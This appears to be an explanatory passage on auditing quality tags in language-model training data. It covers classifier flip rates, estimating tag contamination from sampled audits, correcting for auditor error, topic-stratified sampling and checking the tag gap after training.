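Knowing the source of each passage can help a developer correct a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier with a 5% flip rate scores 1,000 passages from the encyclopedia, one of which is rude. It will flag about 51 passages, and 98% of them will be harmless. The developer could require a higher score before tagging text from that source as bad, or have people check the flagged passages. On the rude forum, a much smaller share of the classifier's flags will be wrong, so it may need no adjustment there.

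### Predicting the gap from an audit

A developer can measure a and b directly by drawing random passages with each tag and having people label them. Passages repeated in the training data should be proportionally more likely to be drawn, since the model trains on them more often.

Suppose the auditors read 500 passages under each tag and find no bad ones under the good tag and 120 good ones under the bad tag. They would estimate b at 24%, give or take 4 points, and a at zero. But if a were 0.6%, a sample of 500 would contain no bad passages about one time in twenty, so the audit only shows that a is probably below 0.6%. (This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) The developer should expect between 72% and 80% of passages to change from bad to good when the user switches tags.

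The remaining uncertainty about a matters more than it seems. If a tenth of the corpus has the bad tag, contamination of 0.6% would mean that the tagger missed one bad passage in fifteen. At the start of a passage, the good tag would then provide about 5 nats of resistance to a hostile prompt, whereas an uncontaminated tag would have no such limit. To show that a is below 0.05%, the auditors would need to read 6,000 passages without finding a bad one.

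Errors by the auditors set another limit. If they wrongly call a share f of good passages bad, and a share m of bad passages good, they will report

reported share = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

If f is 1%, a good tag with a true contamination of 0.05% appears to have about twenty times as much. A developer who knows f and m can find a by subtracting f from the reported share and dividing the result by 1 − f − m. When a is this small, though, it is probably easier to have a second person check every passage the first one calls bad.

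Auditors can find local failures better by sampling a few passages from many topics than by sampling many passages from a few topics. They could spread their 500 passages under the good tag over 100 topics, with five from each. In a balanced topic, all five would be bad if the tags were reversed, and the chance that all five would be good if the tags were random is only 1 in 32. If bad text is rare in a topic, even random tags leave the text under the good tag fairly clean. The auditors therefore need to check the bad tag too, where most of the text would be harmless. Five passages are too few to distinguish a flip rate of 2% from one of 10%, but they are enough to pick out topics for a closer look.

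After training, the same people can label the model's output under each tag, topic by topic, with the sampling temperature at 1. If the measured gap is smaller than predicted from the audit in nearly every topic, the model has probably not learned its tags fully. If the gap matches the prediction but is still too small, the developer needs a better tagger for the topics where the audit found the errors.
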